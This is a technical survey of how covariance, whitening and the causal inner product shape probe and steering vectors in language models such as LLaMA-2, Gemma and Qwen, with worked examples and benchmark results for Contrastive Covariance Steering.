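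Adding αI makes the matrix invertible, but a tiny α does not recover the ideal probe. As α approaches zero, the vector approaches the part of δ outside the span of the within-class deviations. All training examples of a class have the same score along this direction, so the classes look perfectly separated on the training data, but only because there are too few examples to reveal the noise.

More data improves the covariance estimate slowly. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 4,096 directions, so that whitening should do nothing. Even with 16,384 examples, random-matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting this estimate would give some directions nine times the weight of others, when all should be weighted equally.

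Shrinkage reduces such errors by mixing the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity:

(1 − ρ)Σ + ρτI.

This gives the same direction as adding αI with α = ρτ/(1 − ρ). Sadeghi and Becker's best probes had α near τ, which corresponds to ρ of about 0.5, while their best steering vectors correspond to ρ between 0.91 and 0.997. Ledoit and Wolf's popular method automatically chooses ρ to estimate the covariance accurately, which does not necessarily produce a good steering vector.

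The effect of α also depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so the same α can be a sizable correction in one model and negligible in another. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) found that δ generally steered Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 27B more strongly than the inverse-covariance direction, and suggest that estimating the covariance needed many more samples. They set α to 0.0001 for both models, which may have been far too small for Gemma. Their result is stronger evidence against nearly unregularized whitening than against whitening in general.

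Another option is truncation, which keeps only the directions with the most variance. Singh and colleagues did this when they reduced Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions. The remaining covariance is easier to invert, but truncation loses any part of the concept vector δ that lies in the discarded directions, while shrinkage keeps it.

The data used to estimate the covariance matters as much as the choice of α. A covariance estimated from reviews describes how reviews vary, while one estimated from neutral text also includes differences in subject and format. Neither suits every purpose, so a method has to specify which variation it is meant to suppress.

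### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues make this choice explicit and avoid inverting a covariance. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), starts from the centered vector δₜ, the target concept's average activation minus the grand mean. This vector can contain incidental differences in topic, style, formatting or length as well as the concept. CCS is meant to remove these differences by comparing the variation in the target's activations to the variation in other concepts' activations.

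For each concept c, they compute the scatter around the grand mean,

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ,

which combines the spread within the class with the displacement of its average. They then subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, multiplied by a weight r:

A = Sₜ − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts).

CCS finds the k perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix W, that maximize the trace of WᵀAW. This trace is the target's total scatter along those directions minus the penalty for the other concepts' scatter. The maximizing vectors are the eigenvectors of A with the k largest eigenvalues, and the steering vector is WWᵀδₜ, the projection of δₜ onto their span.

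Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second an irrelevant topic. Let δₜ = (1, 1), Σₜ = diag(0.5, 3), and let the other concepts have an average scatter of diag(0.5, 6). With r = 1,

A = [[1, 1], [1, −2]].

Its leading eigenvector points along (1, 0.30). With k = 1, the projection turns δₜ into (1.19, 0.36), and the topic's share of the squared length falls from 50% to 8%. With r = 0, the leading eigenvector would align with the target's own large topic variation, and the topic's share would rise to 89%.

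An inverse covariance also suppresses directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, but it gives the largest weights to directions with the least estimated variance. CCS's projection can only shorten δₜ, so it can't amplify a direction whose estimated variance is small by chance. Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the projection still needs enough examples to estimate the scatter.

They tested CCS at one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using AxBench concepts, the Big Five personality traits, emotions and TruthfulQA. The six baselines included CAA, principal components of the target's activations, and Linear-AcT, which fits a separate affine map to each coordinate at several layers. Linear-AcT resembles the covariance-matching map of Singh and colleagues but leaves out correlations between coordinates.

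A language model scored the outputs in the first three domains. AxBench scores again run from 0 to 2. For personality and emotion, the score is the highest expression rating, from 0 to 100, at any steering strength that kept both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85.

| Domain | Model | No steering | CAA | Best other baseline | CCS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Llama | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
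| AxBench | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| AxBench | Gemma | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality | Llama | 66.9 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| Personality | Qwen | 67.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Personality | Gemma | 60.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotion | Llama | 16.5 | 58.6 | 64.7 | about 78 | 74.3 |
| Emotion | Qwen | 19.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| Emotion | Gemma | 23.2 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

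The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of truthful answers times the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100. CCS scored 80.3 in Llama, 76.8 in Qwen and 92.2 in Gemma. It was the best steering method in all 12 combinations of model and domain. Its largest gain over CAA was 151%, on AxBench with Llama, but it led Linear-AcT by only 0.2 points on personality in the same model. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the steering methods.

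CCS's lead depends partly on the fluency threshold. When Xenos and colleagues raised the threshold from 85 to 90, CCS's average improvement on personality over the unsteered models fell from 29% to 17%, below Linear-AcT's 25%. Linear-AcT's figure excludes one trait in Gemma because no steering strength met the threshold. On emotion, CCS stayed ahead at every threshold.

In a blind study, 23 people rated 296 AxBench responses and ranked CCS and four alternatives, including no steering, in the same order as the language model did. CCS also declined less than CAA in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80% with CCS and from 36% to 10% with CAA.

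### How much the covariance step contributes

CCS changes both the mean and the covariance treatment, so only part of its lead over CAA comes from the covariance step. On AxBench, the projection raised the CAA vector's score by 0.28 to 0.36 points but the grand-mean vector's score by only 0.17 to 0.19. Subtracting the grand mean evidently removes some of what the projection would remove.

CCS's scores also depend on tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept, whereas CAA has only a strength to tune. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS scored 0.61 in Llama and 0.70 in Gemma, which is 0.17 and 0.14 below the tuned scores. These drops remove nearly all of the projection's gain over the grand-mean vector in Llama and most of it in Gemma. With k fixed at 32 and r tuned, the scores rose to 0.75 and 0.82, so r, the weight on other concepts' variation, matters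 more than k.

The cross-validation folds used for tuning came from the evaluation prompts, and AxBench has only ten instructions per concept, so the tuned scores may be somewhat optimistic. On TruthfulQA, the shared setting scored 79.9 in Llama, almost as high as the tuned setting's 80.3. Gemma's score on the same benchmark rose from 84.8 with CAA to 92.2 with CCS. Because the task has only two classes, this gain must come from the projection.

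The experiment with deliberately skewed topics shows the projection's effect more clearly. CCS reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.543, nearly as high as when labels were used to remove the topic. On balanced data, the projection added only about 0.05 points. It seems to help most when the examples are badly confounded, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment results.

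### Covariances that set the strength

A covariance can also help determine when and how much to steer. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer, toward correct mathematical reasoning. They computed Σ⁻¹δ separately for each of several clusters of reasoning patterns. In Qwen3 1.7B, replacing Σ⁻¹δ with δ lowered the scores on all five benchmarks. The score on MATH500, which contains 500 mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 72.6%.

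The method used Σ⁻¹δ both as the steering direction and as a probe that set the strength of the push, based on how far an activation scored below the average for correct reasoning. With δ as the probe, the push on correct reasoning was still 39% as strong as the push on incorrect reasoning. Better detection could therefore explain the whole gain, so the result may not be evidence for whitened steering vectors. One could test this by setting the strength with Σ⁻¹δ and pushing along δ, the combination that LEACE uses for erasure.

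*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses a covariance only to measure distance. It reduces the activations to their principal components, then computes their Mahalanobis distance from a class mean, which is the ordinary distance after whitening. An activation counts as unusual if it is farther from that mean than 95% of the examples.

*GAPS* (2026) avoids estimating correlations. For each coordinate, it fits one Gaussian to the desired concept and another to the undesired concept, which requires only means and variances. It steers a coordinate only if that coordinate's current value is more likely under the undesired concept's Gaussian. This matched or improved the trade-offs of existing methods in all eight combinations of model, method and task. The result supports selective steering but provides little evidence about whitening, because the method ignores all correlations.

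### The atomic inner product

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, have a more ambitious aim, which is to find the right inner product for activations themselves. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few basic units, which they call atoms, and look for an inner product uᵀSv under which the atoms are orthogonal and equally long. If there are as many atoms as dimensions, and the columns of D are the atoms, this means DᵀSD = c²I. The solution is

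S = c²(DDᵀ)⁻¹.

If the amounts of the different atoms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the activations is proportional to DDᵀ, so the atomic inner product is the whitened inner product up to scale.

Orthogonality by itself is not evidence for a particular set of atoms, because any set of linearly independent vectors is orthogonal under some inner product. Hu and colleagues expect many more atoms than dimensions, so the atoms can only be approximately orthogonal. Their argument for replacing the ordinary dot product is weaker in the middle layers. They start from the softmax's symmetry under changes of coordinates and extend it to every layer through the residual stream, but the normalization steps between layers rule out most of those changes.

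Their main geometric finding, across GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma models, is that the typical angle between activations differs from 90° under the ordinary dot product and returns to 90° under the atomic one. But arithmetic alone can produce such a correction. Let m be the mean activation and M the average of xxᵀ over activations x, and define the inner product by M⁻¹. In d dimensions, the average squared length of an activation is then exactly d, while the average inner product of two independently chosen activations is mᵀM⁻¹m, which is never more than 1.

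In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the average inner product is therefore at most 1/4,096 of the average squared length, whatever the activations represent. Inverting M removes nearly all the effect of the common offset, even without subtracting the mean. Angles near 90° show that an inner product has removed this effect, but not that it uses the model's real units.

Hu and colleagues also looked for atoms with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a small number of active units. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the units explained 99.9% of the variation in the activations and scored 99.8% on a measure of how reliably combinations of them can be told apart. These results support the idea that activations have a sparse decomposition, but they don't show that the atomic inner product would improve steering. By the argument for matching means, adding δ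 is the smallest edit under this inner product too.

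## The causal inner product in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

The truth probes, LEACE and the steering corrections all use the covariance of activations. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues instead uses the covariance of the unembedding vectors, and it is meant to make separable concepts, such as language and gender, orthogonal rather than to suppress noise. They also proved in their 2023 paper that any inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal converts a direction for reading a concept into one for steering toward it.

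### Two directions for each concept

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For gender, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". They write this concept as male⇒female because the order determines the sign of the direction. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word's value on one can't be changed freely while its value on the other stays the same.

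A concept W has an unembedding direction γ̄_W if, for every pair, the second word's vector minus the first word's is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. Such a direction is automatically a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "woman" over "man" are both positive multiples of λᵀγ̄_W, though the multiple differs between pairs.

This probe uses a direction built from word pairs, so it isn't affected by correlations in a training set of texts. A probe trained to detect French could also learn to use gender if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men. The corrected truth probe has the same weakness and can lose accuracy when a correlation in its training data disappears.

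Steering requires a second direction, in the space of context embeddings. Compare the contexts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They should give different odds for "queen" over "king" but the same odds for "roi" over "king". If the difference between the context embeddings of all such pairs points the same way, Park and colleagues call that direction λ̄_W. They prove that it satisfies

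λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is separable from W. Adding cλ̄_W to a context embedding therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. Both results compare two words at a time, so the total probability of French words can still change.

Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues compute λ̄_W from γ̄_W. They call uᵀMv, with M symmetric and positive definite, a causal inner product if it is zero for the unembedding directions of any two separable concepts. Then Mγ̄_W meets both conditions above. Its dot product with γ̄_W is γ̄_WᵀMγ̄_W, which is positive, and for any concept Z separable from W, its dot product with γ̄_Z is γ̄_ZᵀMγ̄_W, which is zero. If W and the concepts separable from it span the whole space, only one direction meets the conditions,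 so Mγ̄_W must be λ̄_W up to length.

M thus turns a probe into a displacement, as the activation covariance does in the method of Haufe and colleagues. The two displacements can differ because the activation covariance reflects how activations vary in a set of texts, while M reflects which concepts can vary independently in the vocabulary.

### From separable concepts to Cov(γ)⁻¹

To find M, Park and colleagues make an assumption about the vocabulary, which avoids having to measure thousands of concept directions accurately and solve for the matrix that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Learning that a token drawn uniformly at random is French should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, they assume that the scores λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are uncorrelated over the vocabulary whenever W and Z are separable. The assumption concerns the list of tokens,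 not running text, where language and gender may well be correlated.

Now suppose that there are d mutually separable concepts and that their directions span the d-dimensional space. Scale each direction so that γ̄ᵀMγ̄ = 1 and make them the columns of a matrix G. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The columns are orthogonal under M and have length 1, so GᵀMG = I. Therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The steering directions are the columns of MG. Their scores are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which we can call D⁻¹.
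3. Step 1 gives GᵀM = G⁻¹. Substituting this into step 2 gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

If D is the identity, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹, and so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

Setting D = I is a convenience, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D. The orthogonality conditions put d(d − 1)/2 constraints on M, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, so d numbers remain undetermined (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B).

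The choice of D does not affect the steering direction for any concept in G, because Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W always points in the same direction as Mγ̄_W. It does affect the angles between concepts that are not separable.

The derivation also needs as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions. No one has listed 4,096 such concepts, and many of the 27 that Park and colleagues measured overlap with one another.

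### Four words in two languages

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) in both languages, and the language direction is (1, 1) for both genders. The ordinary cosine between the two directions is 0.71, which suggests that being feminine and being French are closely related.

The covariance of the four vectors and its inverse are

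Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]].

The causal inner product of the two directions is 4 − 4 = 0. To steer toward feminine words, we multiply (1, 0) by the inverse covariance and get (4, −4). The table shows how much each logit changes when we add different vectors to the context embedding:

| Added vector | "king" | "queen" | "roi" | "reine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
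| Gender direction, (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Converted gender direction, (4, −4) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Converted language direction, (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Adding the gender direction itself favors "roi" over "king" as much as it favors "queen" over "king", while adding the converted direction raises only the feminine words.

The example also shows how the choice of D affects similarity. Any vector here is g times the gender direction plus l times the language direction. For any positive a and b, the inner product ag₁g₂ + bl₁l₂ makes gender and language orthogonal, and Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a = b = 4 here. The step from "king" to "reine" changes both concepts, and its cosine with the gender direction is √(a/(a + b)), which is 0.71 if a = b but 0.1 if b = 99a. The theory therefore explains why separable concepts should be orthogonal, but not how similar two related concepts should be.

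The result also depends on the vocabulary. If we remove "reine", the only feminine word left is English, so gender and language are correlated over the vocabulary and the assumption fails. The inverse covariance becomes [[6, −3], [−3, 6]], and the whitened cosine between gender and language rises from 0 to 0.5. The converted gender direction becomes (6, −3), which raises "queen" by 6 and "roi" by 3.

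Real vocabularies lack vectors for some words. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess". The choice of which tokens to count also matters. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) discarded rare and meaningless tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary before whitening it, keeping 186,032 of 256,128. This is sensible, but it gives a different inner product from the full vocabulary.

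### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2-7B

Park and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts. Twenty-two come from the Big Analogy Test Set, which covers verb forms, plurals, opposites and factual relations such as country⇒capital. Four are language pairs, and the last pairs common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". They used only single-token words, which left between 4 pairs (pronoun⇒possessive) and 63 pairs (noun⇒plural) per concept.

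Each direction was estimated by averaging the differences over its word pairs. To check that the pairs agree, each pair was left out in turn and its difference was projected onto the direction computed from the other pairs. For 26 of the concepts, the omitted differences aligned with the direction much better than those of 100,000 random word pairs did.

The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". A likely reason is that the parts of different things have too little in common. A lack of data is an unlikely reason, since this concept had 13 pairs and others passed with only four or five. Thing⇒color, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", passed, but its second word is always a color, so the average difference may capture the step from a noun to a color word rather than the relation between a thing and its own color. The same doubt applies to country⇒capital.

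Next, they used the French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, as a probe on 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. As the theory predicts, the score γ̄ᵀλ tended to be negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages. This is good evidence that word pairs can give working probes, but it doesn't support the causal inner product in particular, because the score is a plain dot product between a probe and a context embedding, and M only affects the length of γ̄.

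The main test of the inner product is a heatmap of its absolute value for all pairs of the 27 concepts. Most pairs are nearly orthogonal, but this alone is weak evidence because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The larger values form blocks, one for verb forms and one for languages. Capitalization also overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while German capitalizes all nouns.

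The blocks partly follow from how the concepts overlap. Suppose the average vectors of English, French and German words, measured from a common center, were orthogonal and equally long. The differences French − English and German − French would still have a cosine of −0.5, because French is added in one and subtracted in the other. We should therefore expect large values between language pairs that share a language under any inner product that treats the languages evenly. The overlap with capitalization is more interesting because it doesn't follow from a shared word list.

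Park and colleagues also ran a sanity check on their assumption. Over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens, the scores for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, while those for two overlapping verb concepts were correlated. This check can't disagree with the heatmap. With λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, the covariance between the scores of W and Z is

γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z,

which is exactly the causal inner product of the two concepts. Because the directions have length 1 under this inner product, the number is also their correlation. The scatter plots therefore show two entries of the heatmap in another form.

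### Turning "king" into "queen"

For the steering test, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write contexts that should be followed by "king". They kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most probable next word, including "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary". They then added αλ̄ to the context embedding for α up to 0.4 and measured the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

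The male⇒female vector raised the first and hardly changed the second. The lower⇒upper vector did the reverse, and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either. The theory predicts this selective control.

The 15 contexts provide less evidence than their number suggests. The edit takes place just before the softmax, so the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is exactly

αλ̄ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")),

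which doesn't depend on the context. Every context gives the same shift, and the shift is a causal inner product between a concept direction and one word pair. A failure would have been possible and informative. But the success mostly repeats, for the words "king", "queen" and "King", what the projections and the heatmap already found.

The most probable words do depend on the context, because all the logits before the edit affect them. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most probable word at α = 0.2, and "king" was no longer among the top five at 0.3. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" became the most probable word at 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most probable word at 0.4 was "woman", which is also feminine but a less natural way to finish the sentence than "queen", which came second.

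Park and colleagues did not report the same edits with γ̄ in place of Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄, which would show how much the conversion matters in practice. It might matter little in LLaMA-2, because ordinary cosines already work fairly well there.

### Ordinary cosines in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

When Park and colleagues drew the heatmap with ordinary cosines, they were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2-7B were again nearly orthogonal. The causal inner product was better in two respects. It greatly reduced the high cosines between the frequent⇒infrequent direction and many concepts that should be separable from it. It also showed the expected overlap of English⇒French with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, whereas the ordinary cosines between English⇒French and the other language pairs were low.

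The overlap with frequency probably comes from the word lists. Many pairs go from a common word to a rarer one, such as "begin" to "beginner", so their average difference includes a step toward rarer words. If token frequency explains much of the variation among unembedding vectors, whitening shrinks that step.

Ordinary cosines would match those under the causal inner product if Cov(γ) were a multiple of the identity, and LLaMA-2 seems fairly close to this case. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) computed the singular values of the centered token matrix in the 7B and 13B chat models, whose squares are proportional to the variances along the matrix's main directions. The values lay in a narrow range, but the plot omits the top and bottom 1%, or about 41 directions at each end in the 7B model. Whitening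 affects those directions most, so the plot does not rule out a problem confined to a few of them, such as token frequency.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) suggest why training might favor Euclidean geometry in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They study a simplified model in which contexts and next tokens reflect binary concepts. They prove that, for one part of the training problem and with suitable starting values, gradient descent gradually aligns a concept's direction among the context embeddings with its direction among the unembedding vectors.

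The steering direction λ̄_W for a concept W satisfies λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for any concept Z separable from W. If λ̄_W is parallel to γ̄_W, then γ̄_W is also orthogonal to γ̄_Z (γ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0), so the ordinary dot product is a causal inner product.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was between 0.97 and 0.99. Jiang and colleagues looked for the same alignment in LLaMA-2-7B, using sentences from books and their translations. The average difference between French and Spanish context embeddings was more similar to the matching and related word-pair directions than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Ordinary geometry is therefore only an approximation in LLaMA-2, which fits the improvement from whitening in the heatmap.

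The approximation failed in Gemma-2B. Ordinary cosines did not reflect which concepts are separable, while the causal inner product still made separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues tentatively attribute this to Gemma's tied embeddings, meaning that the model uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them. Adding a fixed vector to every unembedding vector would change nothing in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma it would also alter the inputs to the first layer, so the location of the origin matters in Gemma.

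However, each concept direction in the heatmap is an average of differences between word vectors, so any shared offset cancels and a meaningful origin can't directly explain the heatmap. An uneven spread of the word vectors can affect the cosines. Tied embeddings might produce such a spread, because the same vectors have to suit both the first layer and the softmax, while the process that Jiang and colleagues describe assumes separate vectors for the two tasks. The two models also differ in vocabulary and training data, so one would need to compare tied and untied versions of the same model to tell whether tying is responsible.

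### Is it the mean or the covariance?

Since the offset cancels from the concept directions, the mean can only enter when one computes the covariance. Suppose someone forgets to subtract it and inverts the average of γγᵀ instead. This matrix is Cov(γ) + μμᵀ, where μ is the mean unembedding vector, and the inner product becomes

uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v − (uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹μ)(vᵀCov(γ)⁻¹μ) / (1 + μᵀCov(γ)⁻¹μ).

The mistake matters only if both u and v have a nonzero whitened inner product with the mean. In the four-word example they do, and the cosine between gender and language changes from 0 to −0.5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most concept directions should be nearly orthogonal to any one vector, so the error should usually be small.

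*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) measured how strongly concept directions in the activations of 17 models avoid the high-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. With the full vocabulary, subtracting the mean changed the average only from −0.274 to −0.271, so whitening rather than centering must have improved the heatmap in Gemma.

Muchane and colleagues found a similar need for whitening when they trained a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2 2B. On the whitened vectors, the learned features for "Queen" included one for royalty, one for women and one for tokens that begin with "qu". They found no coherent features without whitening.

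The offset doesn't cancel here, because the autoencoder works on individual vectors rather than differences. But the preprocessing Muchane and colleagues describe only multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance and doesn't subtract a mean, so the improvement again seems to come from whitening. As evidence, they print examples but give no score. Whitening also changes the scale of the data, and they did not tune the training settings separately for each version, so unsuitable settings may explain some of the failure without whitening.

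### Concepts without a single token

The word-pair method can't represent truthfulness, since no single token makes a sentence such as "The earth is flat" false. It also doesn't suit concepts without an opposite. Lee and colleagues give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, for which other researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even a good pair can differ in more than the intended concept. Nguyen and Leng point out that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a deck of cards. The "qu" feature in Gemma 2 suggests that the vectors do contain such spelling differences. Averaging over pairs removes them only if the other pairs don't share them. A token can also have several uses. The French word "est" is also the beginning of "estuary" and "estrogen", so its vector must also represent part of these English words.

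Nguyen and Leng replace word pairs with pairs of prompts. For each pair i they compute the difference dᵢ between the activations for the two prompts, map it into a whitened space, and scale it to length 1. They assume that the results scatter around the concept direction according to the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian for points on a sphere. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the direction is then the sum of the scaled vectors. Mapped back to activation space, it is

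Σᵢ dᵢ / √(dᵢᵀCov(γ)dᵢ),

up to length. The ordinary version divides each dᵢ by its usual length instead.

In LLaMA-2, the two versions and the plain difference in means all gave almost the same directions. Nguyen and Leng attribute the agreement between the two versions to the even spread of the token vectors. Another reason is that the covariance in the formula only determines how much weight each prompt pair receives. It never rotates an individual difference, as multiplying by an inverse covariance would. If all the dᵢ pointed in the same direction, the two versions would agree exactly, whatever the covariance. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the choice of inner product is unimportant.

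They also repeated the "king" experiment at LLaMA-2-7B's last layer, taking activations from the same word lists. Their gender direction favored "queen", their capitalization direction favored "King", and their French⇒Spanish direction had little effect. A method based on principal components moved the gender and capitalization results the wrong way. This may be less of a failure than it seems, because a principal component's sign is arbitrary and flipping it would reverse the shift.

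*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) keeps the token vectors and represents a word by the sequence of its tokens' vectors. It reports that these vectors are linearly independent for over 99% of the words tested, which is expected because three or four vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always independent.

Averaging the token vectors doesn't work either. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that a sum or mean gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same vector. A model's activations can differ between the two phrases, but the unembedding matrix has no entry for either.

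### More languages and earlier layers

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest follow-up on language pairs. Marinov and colleagues computed a direction for each of the 28 pairs among eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance, in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the exceptions, which tended to involve similar languages. As in LLaMA-2, directions involving German overlapped with capitalization.

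The 28 directions are far from independent. If the word lists matched perfectly, eight languages would give only seven independent differences. Each pair shares a language with 12 of the other 27 pairs, so the informative exceptions are those among the 15 pairs that share none. Even these could partly reflect spelling, because related languages share many tokens.

In the steering experiments, adding the converted directions shifted the log-odds of the target words in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the generated text. The effect depended heavily on context and on how words split into tokens. A last-layer edit changes log-odds by a fixed amount by construction, but generation requires a long series of suitable tokens, including fragments that belong to no word pair.

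The causal inner product is also still restricted to the final layer. The unembedding vectors are the same for every input, but later layers can transform an earlier activation differently in each context. Hu and colleagues give this difference as their reason for basing their atomic inner product on activations.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) instead starts from the output, measuring a concept by the total probability of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. It then uses the derivatives of the later layers to calculate how a small change in an intermediate activation would affect that probability. The calculation weights each token by its current probability, as Cov[γ | λ] does, so the resulting direction can vary with context, unlike Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

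## WordNet hierarchies and the random-word controls

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so the word-pair method can't give it a direction. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to such concepts. Their central claim, which concerns hierarchies, is that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" once the unembedding vectors are centered and whitened. Critics replied that nonsense categories and random vectors show the same orthogonality.

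### A concept vector with a length

Let g(y) be the centered and whitened unembedding vector of token y:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − μ),

where μ is the mean over the vocabulary. In these coordinates the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product, and the same direction serves for reading a concept and for steering toward it.

Steering toward "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal word against another. Otherwise the vector would stand for a mixture of "animal" and, say, "dog". The logits of "cat" and "dog" must therefore rise equally, so all animal words have the same dot product with the animal direction. By the same reasoning, all other words share a dot product too, and moving the origin can make it zero. For a unit vector u in the animal direction, this gives

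uᵀg(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not.

The number b provides a length, which the directions from word pairs lack. Park and colleagues define the concept vector as a = bu, so aᵀg(y) = ‖a‖² for every animal word.

As in mean-centered steering, the mean matters because a vector for a single concept isn't a difference between two vectors, so it depends on the choice of origin. The theory requires an origin at which words outside the category have a projection of zero. Park and colleagues approximate this origin with the vocabulary mean, because it puts the projection of a random token close to zero.

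Orthogonality follows in one line if the vector m for "mammal" is the average of the mammal words. Every mammal is an animal, so every mammal word has a dot product of ‖a‖² with a, and so does their average. Therefore

aᵀ(m − a) = ‖a‖² − ‖a‖² = 0.

Park and colleagues prove the result without assuming that concept vectors are averages. They also prove that "bird" minus "mammal" is orthogonal to "animal" and to "animal" minus "plant".

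Real animal words don't all have the same dot product with any direction. Park and colleagues therefore look for the direction in which a category's words have a large mean relative to their spread. If μ_w and Σ_w are the mean and covariance of the whitened vectors in category w, that direction is Σ_w⁻¹μ_w. This is the corrected probe of the truth experiments, with the vocabulary mean in place of the average false statement. They scale it to a unit vector u_w and set

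ℓ_w = (u_wᵀμ_w) u_w.

A category may have only 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so they estimate Σ_w with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage method. They note that the resulting vector is similar to the plain average μ_w, although individual words scatter more when projected onto the average.

### Nearly a thousand categories in Gemma-2B

The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links each set to more general ones. Park and colleagues gave each category all the words below it, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms, and kept categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. The results were much the same for verbs and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B as for nouns in Gemma.

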